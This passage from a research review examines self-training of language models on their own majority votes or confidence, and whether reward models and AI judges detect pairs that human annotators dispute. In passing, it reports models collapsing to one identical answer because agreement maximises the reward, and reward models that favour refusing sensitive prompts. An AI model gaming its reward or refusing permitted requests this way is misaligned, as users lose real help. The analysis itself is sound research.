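Average scores can hide losses on particular problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked accuracy on individual problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems suffered a lasting drop in accuracy and only 0.2% counted as newly learned, while average accuracy stayed stable or rose slightly. The losses depended heavily on the model, and for Qwen3-4B the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%.

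### Why a narrow majority becomes unanimous

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, who are a different group from the one behind SSRM, explain such results with a "rich-get-richer" theorem. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training could fully optimize the reward in each round, the new probability would be

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

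where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. With β = 1 and a start of 0.55, the probability rises to 0.77, 0.90 and 0.96 in three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but the theorem shows that p still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every step makes it more probable.

This calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is right. Self-training can make a correct answer at 55% reliable, but it can also entrench a wrong one and turn an even-handed response to a value dispute into a one-sided one.

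He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own certainty as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Longer training can ruin the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared majority votes with true answers as the source of rewards. On two collections of math problems, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers. On a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the model trained on votes improved for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, giving practically the same final answer to every problem. That behavior earns the highest reward because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that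 all but one of the models it tested had problems during prolonged training on majority votes or on their own confidence.

### Filtering by agreement

A filter can prevent some of this. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the hard collection with the most lopsided votes, the model kept improving through three passes over the data and did about as well as a model trained on the whole collection with true answers. *SelectTTRL* (2026) also kept most of the gains with a selected subset of questions, and argues that votes on extremely difficult questions are unreliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the leading answer only if it is well ahead of the others, which is close to a confidence filter.

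These results support confidence filtering for problems with a right answer. But *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) points out that the filter removes the cases from which the model has most to learn. The paper examined 9,218 problems on which at most six of a model's eight attempts agreed. On 28% of them, the most common answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts, so a filter that required half would discard them.

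Agreement among a model's answers may also be a poor guide to correctness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions. Majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. A rule that accounted for the level of agreement barely changed the result.

Even a filter that never accepts a wrong answer can leave few difficult cases in the training data. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on its own solutions to 7,980 math problems. They kept a solution only if its final answer matched the known one. The original problems were spread evenly over five difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the kept solutions and the hardest almost none. Over five rounds, problems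 that the model always solved took up a growing share of the training data.

To correct this, Guo and colleagues gave difficult problems more weight by repeating the scarce solutions until every solved problem appeared equally often. The average score on three tests then rose from 40.98 to 42.78. Repetition can't help with problems for which the model has no solution, which is the overlap problem again.

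### When wrong labels cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence that a feedback loop is not inevitable. It points out that a model learns from many problems at once, so a wrong label on one problem has little influence even on the model's answer to that problem. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong labels in a batch push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of the right labels add up.

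In a test where rewards were based on true answers, reversing 20% of them at random left the average direction of training unchanged. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length changed the direction so much that its cosine with the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the two coincide. Errors in majority votes had an effect like that of the random reversals.

A model can recover on problems where its majority answer is wrong. The researchers kept 134 very difficult problems out of training, and the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. He, Zuo and colleagues found a similar effect with just 32 training problems. The majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them, but the model still improved on other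 tests.

Training on true answers nevertheless worked better. On all of MATH-500, it improved the accuracy of single answers by 26.2 points, while majority-vote training improved it by 23.7, a benefit ratio of 0.90. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by 9.9 points with true answers but only 2.6 with majority votes, a ratio of 0.26, so majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably.

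Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when errors lean the same way, as when one misconception affects many problems. Errors on value disputes may well follow this pattern. A reward model that favors refusal on one sensitive request probably does so on thousands of others. If a filter keeps those pairs, their labels will all favor refusal and reinforce one another, whereas unrelated arithmetic errors would tend to cancel out.

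## Do reward models know which cases people dispute?

A confidence filter removes disputed pairs only if the model is less confident about them. In the most direct test so far, the confidence of standard reward models did not help identify the pairs that people disputed. Language models used as judges do somewhat better, especially when their confidence comes from averaging several differently prompted answers. Most published calibration figures don't show whether confidence falls when people disagree, because they measure whether a model is right rather than whether people agree.

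### Two meanings of calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model can be calibrated to correctness or to human agreement. If it is calibrated to correctness, it picks the right answer in 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.8. If it is calibrated to human agreement, 80% of people, on average, would choose the model's pick in those pairs.

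The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |share right in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. An error of zero is perfect.

A model can pass the first test and fail the second when the majority label counts as the right answer. Suppose people are unanimous on 500 pairs and split 60–40 on another 500. A model picks the majority's answer in 90% of each group, always with a confidence of 0.9. Its calibration error against the majority labels is zero. On average, 90% of people agree with its picks on the unanimous pairs, but only 58% agree on the split ones (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). A filter with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would keep all 1,000 pairs.

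Testing calibration against individual votes checks only averages. The picks in this example have an average support of 74%, so a model that gave every pair a confidence of 0.74 would have no calibration error against the votes but couldn't tell a settled pair from a disputed one. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with weather forecasts. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, a test that pools the days shows no error. A filter can remove disputed pairs only if the model is less confident on them than on the rest, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee that.

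### What the correctness figures leave out

Recent reward models are well calibrated to correctness. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 186,000 answers from real chatbot conversations, using the user's next message to judge each answer. Its calibration error was 2.76% on a test with one correct answer per pair, against 8.81% for an older model, ArmoRM. (Half of the test pairs were used to fit the curve that converts score gaps to probabilities.) When they kept only predictions with a score gap above 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy rose from just under 80% to 87%. The discarded predictions must therefore have been right roughly two thirds of the time.

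So the score gap was a fair guide to likely errors. But the pipeline had removed much of the disagreement from the data before training began. It dropped messages without clear feedback, and where users had complained about a refusal, another language model decided whether the complaint was justified. This last step corrected only about 572 labels. Without it, the smaller of the two WildReward models chose the refusal for sensitive prompts 29% of the time instead of 90%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts rose from 72% to 97%. People often disagree about whether a particular refusal was justified, and here a few hundred labels on that question determined whether the reward model usually favored refusing sensitive prompts.

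*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 5.18% on RewardBench for OPRM, a model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Two peaks in those probabilities could represent two camps of annotators, which the paper lists as an advantage. However, its calibration test merges the ratings into bad, normal and good and compares them with labels verified by GPT-4o and people. The main experiments don't compare the predicted spread with annotators' votes. The best-calibrated version also learns to concentrate probability between 7 and 9 for good answers and between 1 and 3 for bad ones, which makes a second peak less likely.

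Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where most prompts come with four answers, one of them correct. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers left out the "Ties" category, whose prompts have several correct answers, because it doesn't fit a format with one winner. Including it would have tested whether models can identify equally good answers, but not whether they can identify answers that people disagree about. Gemma's improved calibration under SSRM has the same limitation because it is based on one recorded label per pair.

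### How often people disagree, and about what

Public preference datasets usually contain only several people's combined votes, but Zhang and colleagues got permission to release the individual annotations behind two of them. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They chose one answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the scores for about 12,000 pairs into preferences, counting a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

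A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless everyone had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators had a significant preference for one answer and others had a significant preference for the other.

The label "diverging" is rough because each pair has so few votes. If 90% of people prefer one answer, four randomly chosen annotators will still disagree 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). If people split 70–30, the four will all agree 25% of the time. Some pairs are therefore labeled diverging because of one unusual vote, and some that people really do dispute get unanimous votes.

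To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
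|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors that some annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

People disagreed far more about style and unclear requests than about safety. If safety contributed to the disagreement in 16% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, it did so in about 6% of all MultiPref pairs. The zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect its prompts, since MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which tend to cause disagreement about refusals.

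Style disputes, like the one over the length of the necklace answer, are contested cases with little at stake. The error category mostly contains hard cases and noise. A developer who counted every diverging pair as a value dispute would get a total several times too high, even in MultiPref.

### Small gaps do not find the disputes

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs held out from training. Some of the models used the Bradley–Terry loss. Others predicted the HelpSteer2 scores directly by minimizing the squared error. For a model of this second kind, trained on the combined scores, the average gap between the two predicted scores was:

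| What the annotators thought | Average gap |
|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| They had significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| They diverged (all such pairs) | 1.22 |
| They agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

The gap is slightly smaller on disputed pairs, and it shrinks less for serious disputes than for disputes in general. It is smallest on pairs that people agreed were about equally good, so a filter on this model would discard those harmless ties first.

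The Bradley–Terry model for MultiPref had an average confidence of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 on pairs they agreed were ties. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. Skywork-Reward, a public model with 27 billion parameters, had an average confidence of 0.76 even on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

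AUROC measures how well confidence separates the groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with significant disagreement has a narrower score gap than a randomly chosen pair with agreement. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the last three models in the table, which predict a spread of judgments, the researchers replaced the score gap with a measure that uses the spread.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
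|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron Reward, 70B | 0.40 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Score prediction, combined scores | – | 0.49 |
| Score prediction, all scores | – | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

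None of the single-score models beat guessing. If the test sets had the same share of serious disputes as the full datasets, they contained only 55 to 75 such pairs each, and chance could move an AUROC by about 0.08 up or down. Most of the single-score results are within that distance of 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Nemotron's 0.40 is slightly outside it, which suggests that its score gaps were wider on disputed pairs than on agreed ones.

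Training on every vote didn't help, even though the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the split of opinion. That result applies to pairs whose votes the model was trained on. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text how divided people will be, and a single score per answer leaves it little room to represent this. It can only give the two answers similar scores, which is also how it represents answers that are equally good.

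### A reward with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of judgments for each answer. In the mean-variance model of Zhang and colleagues, the reward for answer A follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The mean says how good people find the answer on average, and the standard deviation says how much they differ. The difference between two rewards is then also normal, with

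mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ reflects that someone who likes one answer will probably like a very similar one. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

To connect the difference to actual votes, the method divides the number line into regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference for A, and anything higher a significant preference for A. The same cutoffs on the negative side mark preferences for B. The area under the normal curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators giving that label. Training fits these shares to the actual ones by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions.

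If both answers in a pair have the same mean and ρ is zero, the model's predictions depend on their standard deviations. When both standard deviations are 0.3, it predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. When both are 2, it predicts that 14% will call a tie, 30% will significantly prefer A, and another 30% will significantly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model would give a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

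To flag disputes, the researchers compute |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on 500 other pairs. A lower result means a dispute is more likely. With λ = 1, the calm tie scores −0.6 and the dispute scores −4.

The older mean-variance method learns only from which answer won, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences. It also treats the two answers' rewards as independent, and it picked the answer that annotators preferred only 53% to 57% of the time. The new method reached 66% and 68%, about the same as Bradley–Terry, so recognizing disputes did not reduce accuracy. The third distributional model predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and flags an answer if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. It had the highest AUROC, but it needs separate scores for each answer, which MultiPref doesn't have.

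An AUROC of 0.65 still means that a disputed pair and an agreed pair are ranked in the wrong order 35% of the time. The researchers also ran the third model on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts whose answers it rated most divisive. In 42% of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused. This kind of split accounted for only 4% to 5% of disagreements in the two training datasets, so the model seems to have learned that refusals divide people from relatively few examples.

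### What a filter would keep

Suppose that 390 of 1,000 unlabeled pairs are disputed, as in MultiPref, and a filter keeps the 400 pairs with the highest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to disagreement, 39% of the kept pairs, or 156, would be disputed. With Nemotron's AUROC of 0.40, the filter would keep about 189 disputed pairs. With an AUROC of 0.65, the highest in the table, it would keep about 107, which is still more than a quarter of the new training data. The estimates of 189 and 107 assume that confidence has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread for disputed and agreed pairs, and that the AUROC is the same for mild and serious disputes.

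Each of those pairs goes into the data with a single winner, so the pairs the filter keeps do more harm than the pairs it drops. The earlier calculation assumed that confidence tracks agreement, so only mild disputes were recorded as settled, such as the one whose dissent fell from 15% to 1.5%. If confidence doesn't track agreement, pairs on which people are evenly divided can also be recorded as settled.

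When a model picks winners in disputed pairs, its choices may also favor one side. Zhang and colleagues asked a language-model judge to compare answers and allowed it to declare a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed on a winner. When annotators had disagreed over complying or refusing, the complying answer won 68% of the judge's comparisons and lost 18%. When both answers were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons, while those that simply stated an inability to help won 22%. If such a judge labeled a training set, its labels in disputes over complying or refusing would favor complying almost four times as often as refusing.

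On HelpSteer2, the judge picked a winner in 57% of diverging pairs, compared with 65% of agreed preferences. The datasets differ on this, and how often the judge calls a tie may depend on what the dispute is about.

### Judges that abstain

Research on language models that judge only when confident is more encouraging. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) aim for a judge that matches the human majority at a rate the user sets in advance. Using a few hundred human-labeled pairs, they start from a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it step by step as long as an upper estimate of the error rate stays within the user's limit. A cheap model judges first and passes the pairs it is unsure about to a stronger one.

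The confidence measure, Simulated Annotators, shows the judge a few example pairs with labels from one annotator before asking for its own preference. It repeats this with other annotators' examples, usually five sets in all, and averages the probabilities. If different sets lead the judge to different preferences, the average moves toward 0.5.

The researchers tested whether the judge abstained on pairs that people find subjective by collecting three to five human votes per pair on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Agreement, measured as the share of votes for the more popular answer, averaged 90.2% on the pairs the judge decided and 81.5% on those where it abstained. Differences in length and wording between the answers did not explain the abstentions.

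These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because the more popular of two answers always gets at least half the votes. Even if three voters chose at random, the majority's share would average 75%. If every pair had three votes, the figures would mean that 56% of the abstained pairs had a dissenter, against 29% of the judged ones. So confidence tracks disagreement here, but loosely. If the judge decided half of all pairs, about a third of the pairs with a dissenter would be among those it decided.

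The threshold matters as much as the confidence measure. When the researchers took GPT-4 Turbo's confidence at face value and set the threshold at 0.85, the judge decided 95% of the Chatbot Arena pairs but met the target of 85% agreement with human labels in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data. With the threshold fitted to human labels, a system of three judges decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of the splits. SSRM also takes confidence at face value, with a threshold of 0.8.

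### Training a judge on the split

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train a judge to state the share of people who would prefer answer B. One of their methods needs only a single vote per pair. The judge states a probability p and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of voters choose B, the average reward is

1 − 0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p²,

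which is highest at p = 0.7. An exaggerated answer of 0.95 would earn more from most voters but lose more than that on the rest.

In tests, the method reduced the mean squared error between the stated and the actual share. For Gemma-2-9B, the error fell from 0.116, using the model's ordinary probabilities, to 0.076 after training, which reduced the typical error from about 34 percentage points to 28. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from 0.178 to 0.089, which reduced the typical error from about 42 points to 30. Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, probably because the model saw a wider range of prompts.

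Temperature scaling, a simpler method, achieves much of the gain. It divides Gemma's outputs by a single fitted constant before converting them to probabilities, and it gave an error of 0.084. It can't help a filter that keeps a fixed share of pairs, because it pulls all the probabilities toward 0.5 without changing their order.

A larger problem is that the votes came from copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each instructed to answer as a randomly chosen character, rather than from people. Disagreement among characters played by one language model may be more regular than disagreement among people, and therefore easier to learn. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 comparisons with votes from three human experts. Gemma matched the majority on 73% of them, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but the test scored only the majority label, so it is still unknown whether the stated probabilities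 match human splits.

### A judge that matches the middle

A language-model judge can agree well with people's average ratings on disputed items without recognizing that the items are disputed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with human raters on three software-engineering tasks. In one task, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. For half of the messages, ratings of how well the message explained the reason for the change were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

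On this disputed half, GPT-4 matched the median human rating slightly better than individual people did, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40, but comparing that figure with GPT-4's 0.63 exaggerates its lead, because a median is steadier than any one person's rating and so easier to match.

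The selection of disputed items can create a false lead as well. On code summaries whose three raters all gave different scores for content, GPT-4 Turbo was again far ahead of the humans. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human had an even bigger lead than GPT-4 Turbo did on the same summaries. Anyone whose ratings play no part in picking the disputed items will look good next to the people whose ratings do. (The comparison by Jung and colleagues avoids this trap because the judge's confidence sorted the pairs, not the human votes.)

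Newer models did not consistently do better. Over all 400 messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had agreement scores of 0.60 to 0.64 on the same question, below GPT-4's 0.75 and a held-out person's 0.78. The study recorded the judges' ratings but not their confidence, so it can't show whether they were less sure about disputed messages. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more capable models will solve the problem by themselves.

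### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.49 for single-score reward models, while those in *Trust or Escalate* run as high as 0.76. Part of the difference arises because the *Trust or Escalate* figures measure how well low confidence predicts that the judge's pick will differ from the majority's. If people split 60–40 and the judge sides with the 60, the pick counts as correct, and high confidence in it improves the score. *Trust or Escalate* also leaves out ties, and pairs that people agree are tied are the easiest to mistake for disputes when the only clue is a narrow gap in scores.

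The rest of the difference can be traced within the results of Jung and colleagues, who varied the model, the measure of confidence and the dataset:

| Judge | Dataset | ECE, model's own probability | ECE, Simulated Annotators | AUROC, model's own probability | AUROC, Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat answers | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| | Summaries | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
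| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chat answers | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| | Summaries | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Chat answers | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| | Summaries | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

On chat answers, the smallest model's own probability had an AUROC of 0.46, which is slightly below chance and in the range of the single-score reward models. Stronger models' probabilities did better on both datasets. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked poorly even for GPT-4 Turbo, with an AUROC of 0.55 on both datasets.

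Simulated Annotators helped every judge, apparently more by asking the question in several ways and averaging the results than by imitating people. With randomly assigned labels in the examples, GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error on chat answers still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, most of the way to the 0.095 it reached with real annotators' labels. Developers of reward models could try something similar with several models trained on the same data, although models that share a bias will agree even on disputed pairs.

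Some disputes are easier to predict from the text than others. Summaries of the same post differ mainly in accuracy and coverage, and all three judges had higher AUROCs on them than on open-ended chat. Value disputes may be even harder to predict. On the most divided moral dilemmas in the study by Russo and colleagues, OpenAI's models gave verdicts that leaned much further to one side than people's did, so repeated sampling from one model doesn't reliably reveal that kind of disagreement. More hopefully, the distributional model found refusal disputes in WildBench, but it had learned from the individual scores of several people, which a self-training pipeline with one label per pair doesn't have.

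## What do experiments find when uncertain or disputed pairs are removed?

Removing doubtful labels usually raises a reward model's score on tests that accept one answer per pair. These tests provide little evidence about whether the model still recognizes real disagreements, and some give higher scores to models that don't. In an experiment that compared five ways of handling human disagreement, training only on unanimous cases worked worst, but that training set was also by far the smallest. Nearly all of these studies filter human labels, so they provide only indirect evidence about pseudo-labels.

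### A filter that drops the odd label out

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, make a strong case for removal. Their method, SelectiveRM, leaves out the labels that fit worst with the rest while the reward model trains. It learns from single answers with a label of good or bad, not from pairs. At each step it compares every recorded label i with every prediction j and computes a cost:

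C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j).

The first term is the distance in meaning between the two answers, calculated from the lists of numbers z that a frozen language model produces for them. The second is the loss from comparing the recorded label r_i with the predicted label r̂_j. Optimal transport then matches labels to predictions so that the total over both terms is as small as possible. Ordinary optimal transport must match every label, including the wrong ones, but SelectiveRM only has to match a set share of them, κ. The labels that would add the most to the total stay unmatched and don't affect training.

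A label has a high loss if it contradicts the model's predictions for similar answers. Careless clicks usually do this, but so do sincere minority opinions. Suppose 100 people each judge one of 100 nearly identical answers, 70 say "good" and 30 say "bad", and the model has learned to give "good" a probability of 0.7. Each "good" label then has a loss of 0.36 and each "bad" label a loss of 1.20. If the quota is to keep 70% of this group's labels, the plan with the lowest total loss drops all 30 dissenting labels.

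The researchers tested the method on three datasets after reversing a fifth of the training labels. Compared with ordinary training, the mean squared error on intact test labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A version that used the full cost but had to match every label reached 0.067, 0.116 and 0.072. Leaving labels out therefore accounted for about a fifth of the improvement on HelpSteer, about two thirds on UltraFeedback and about half on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best value of κ was close to the share of intact training labels. Chatbots trained with the filtered reward model were also somewhat better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers. On one such test, a Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

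This setup favors filtering. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, a model that learns the training data perfectly gives a probability of 0.8 to an answer that is certainly good. Measured against the unreversed label, that is a squared error of 0.04, which a method can remove by raising the probability to 1. If opinion were really split 80–20, raising it to 1 would be a mistake. Test labels with many dissenting judgments could have revealed that mistake, but Pan and colleagues chose these three datasets because they seemed to contain few doubtful labels. Language models had also supplied all the labels in one dataset and some in another.

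### What an estimate of 39% noise means

To choose the datasets, the researchers ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which a model's predictions contradict:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
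| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dialogue dataset that many reward-model studies use, and SHP is based on Reddit votes. Pan and colleagues interpret the last column as the share of noisy preferences. With two possible labels, an error rate of 48% would make the labels barely more accurate than random guessing.

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF also looks too high to be an error rate. If two annotators each erred 39% of the time, independently, they would agree on 0.61² + 0.39² = 52% of pairs. But *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 60% to 70% from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the same assumption, those rates correspond to errors in 18% to 28% of labels, even if every sincere disagreement is counted as an error.

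Part of the excess may come from the format of HH-RLHF, which records which of two answers annotators preferred. If Cleanlab evaluated each answer by itself, as the rest of the SelectiveRM work does, a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabeled. A weak classifier would also raise the figure, because it contradicts many correct labels. The 39% is therefore best read as the share of labels that contradicted one model's predictions, which includes labeling mistakes, dissent and the model's own errors.

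A developer who set κ by this estimate, as Pan and colleagues recommend, would discard about two fifths of HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues didn't run that experiment, and they didn't train on the two datasets where a filter would have the most human disagreement to remove.

### Pairs that a model struggles to learn

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses HH-RLHF as its main dataset. The researchers trained a reward model for several passes over the data and recorded its loss on every pair after each pass. Most pairs had a low, steady loss, and the researchers call these robust. Non-robust pairs had a high loss because the model's predictions kept contradicting the recorded label. On ambiguous pairs, the loss swung up and down and the predictions were close to random. When the researchers read some of the ambiguous pairs, they found many whose two responses people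 would struggle to tell apart.

They then trained new reward models on a robust half of the data, an ambiguous half, a non-robust half and the full set, and used each one to train a chatbot. With GPT-4 as the judge, the chatbot from the robust half beat the chatbot from the full set. Removing half of a dataset normally costs something, so the benefit can't be a side effect of quantity. (Three halves of one dataset have to overlap, so the categories are less distinct than their names suggest.)

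Their own method, collaborative reward modeling (CRM), doesn't fix the categories in advance. It trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose recorded labels it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains on that selection. The share of pairs kept is one minus the estimated noise rate. A confidence filter would keep a pair if the model assigned a high probability to the recorded label being wrong, whereas CRM drops those pairs first, followed by pairs the model scores almost equally.

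The table shows the accuracy of a small Llama model trained on HH-RLHF:

| Labels reversed on purpose | HH-RLHF test: standard | HH-RLHF test: CRM | RewardBench: standard | RewardBench: CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

The first row is the most informative because nobody had tampered with its labels. CRM improved accuracy by 4 points on held-out human choices from the same dataset and by 11 points on RewardBench. On this evidence, many of the labels used in ordinary training on HH-RLHF don't help predict other labels.

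But accuracy can't show whether a model has lost sight of a disagreement. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and a model that gives it 0.95 both correctly predict about 60% of individual votes. Their average log loss would differ, at 0.67 for the first and 1.23 for the second. Zhang, Jing and colleagues report accuracy and GPT-4's verdicts, so a version of CRM that had erased every minority view would have scored just as well.

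### Ten models vote on the labels

In the earlier study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked more closely at which labels do harm. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' score gaps between the chosen and the rejected answer, and they call this average preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher in those pairs, even though they had trained on the labels.

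Their examples support removal well. One user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. That pair has a strength of −5.86. Another user wants an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask what kind. That pair has a strength of 0.0027, and removing it loses nothing of value. The highest-strength example, at 9.16, is a refusal to give out a singer's home address.

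GPT-4's agreement with the annotators also rose with strength. In groups of 500 held-out pairs, it was 96% for the strongest group, 54% for the group nearest zero and 16% for the weakest. The researchers then sorted the training set by strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs about as useful as normal data.

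The lowest fifth could consist of sincere dissent rather than mistakes, because both would produce the same results. If people split 60–40 on a set of similar pairs, a reward model trained only on the minority's labels will match about 40% of held-out labels, which is worse than chance. Reversing those training labels raises the figure to 60%.

One of their results suggests something other than random error. They checked the models against three sets of held-out labels: the original human ones, GPT-4's, and the subset on which the two agreed. Ordinary training peaked higher than the noise-reducing methods on the human labels, but not on the other two sets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to fitting noise, but random errors in the training data can't help a model predict labels it has never seen. If the higher peak was more than luck, ordinary training had learned a systematic pattern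 in the annotators' choices that is absent from GPT-4's. That pattern could be a shared bad habit, such as rewarding length, or a shared opinion.

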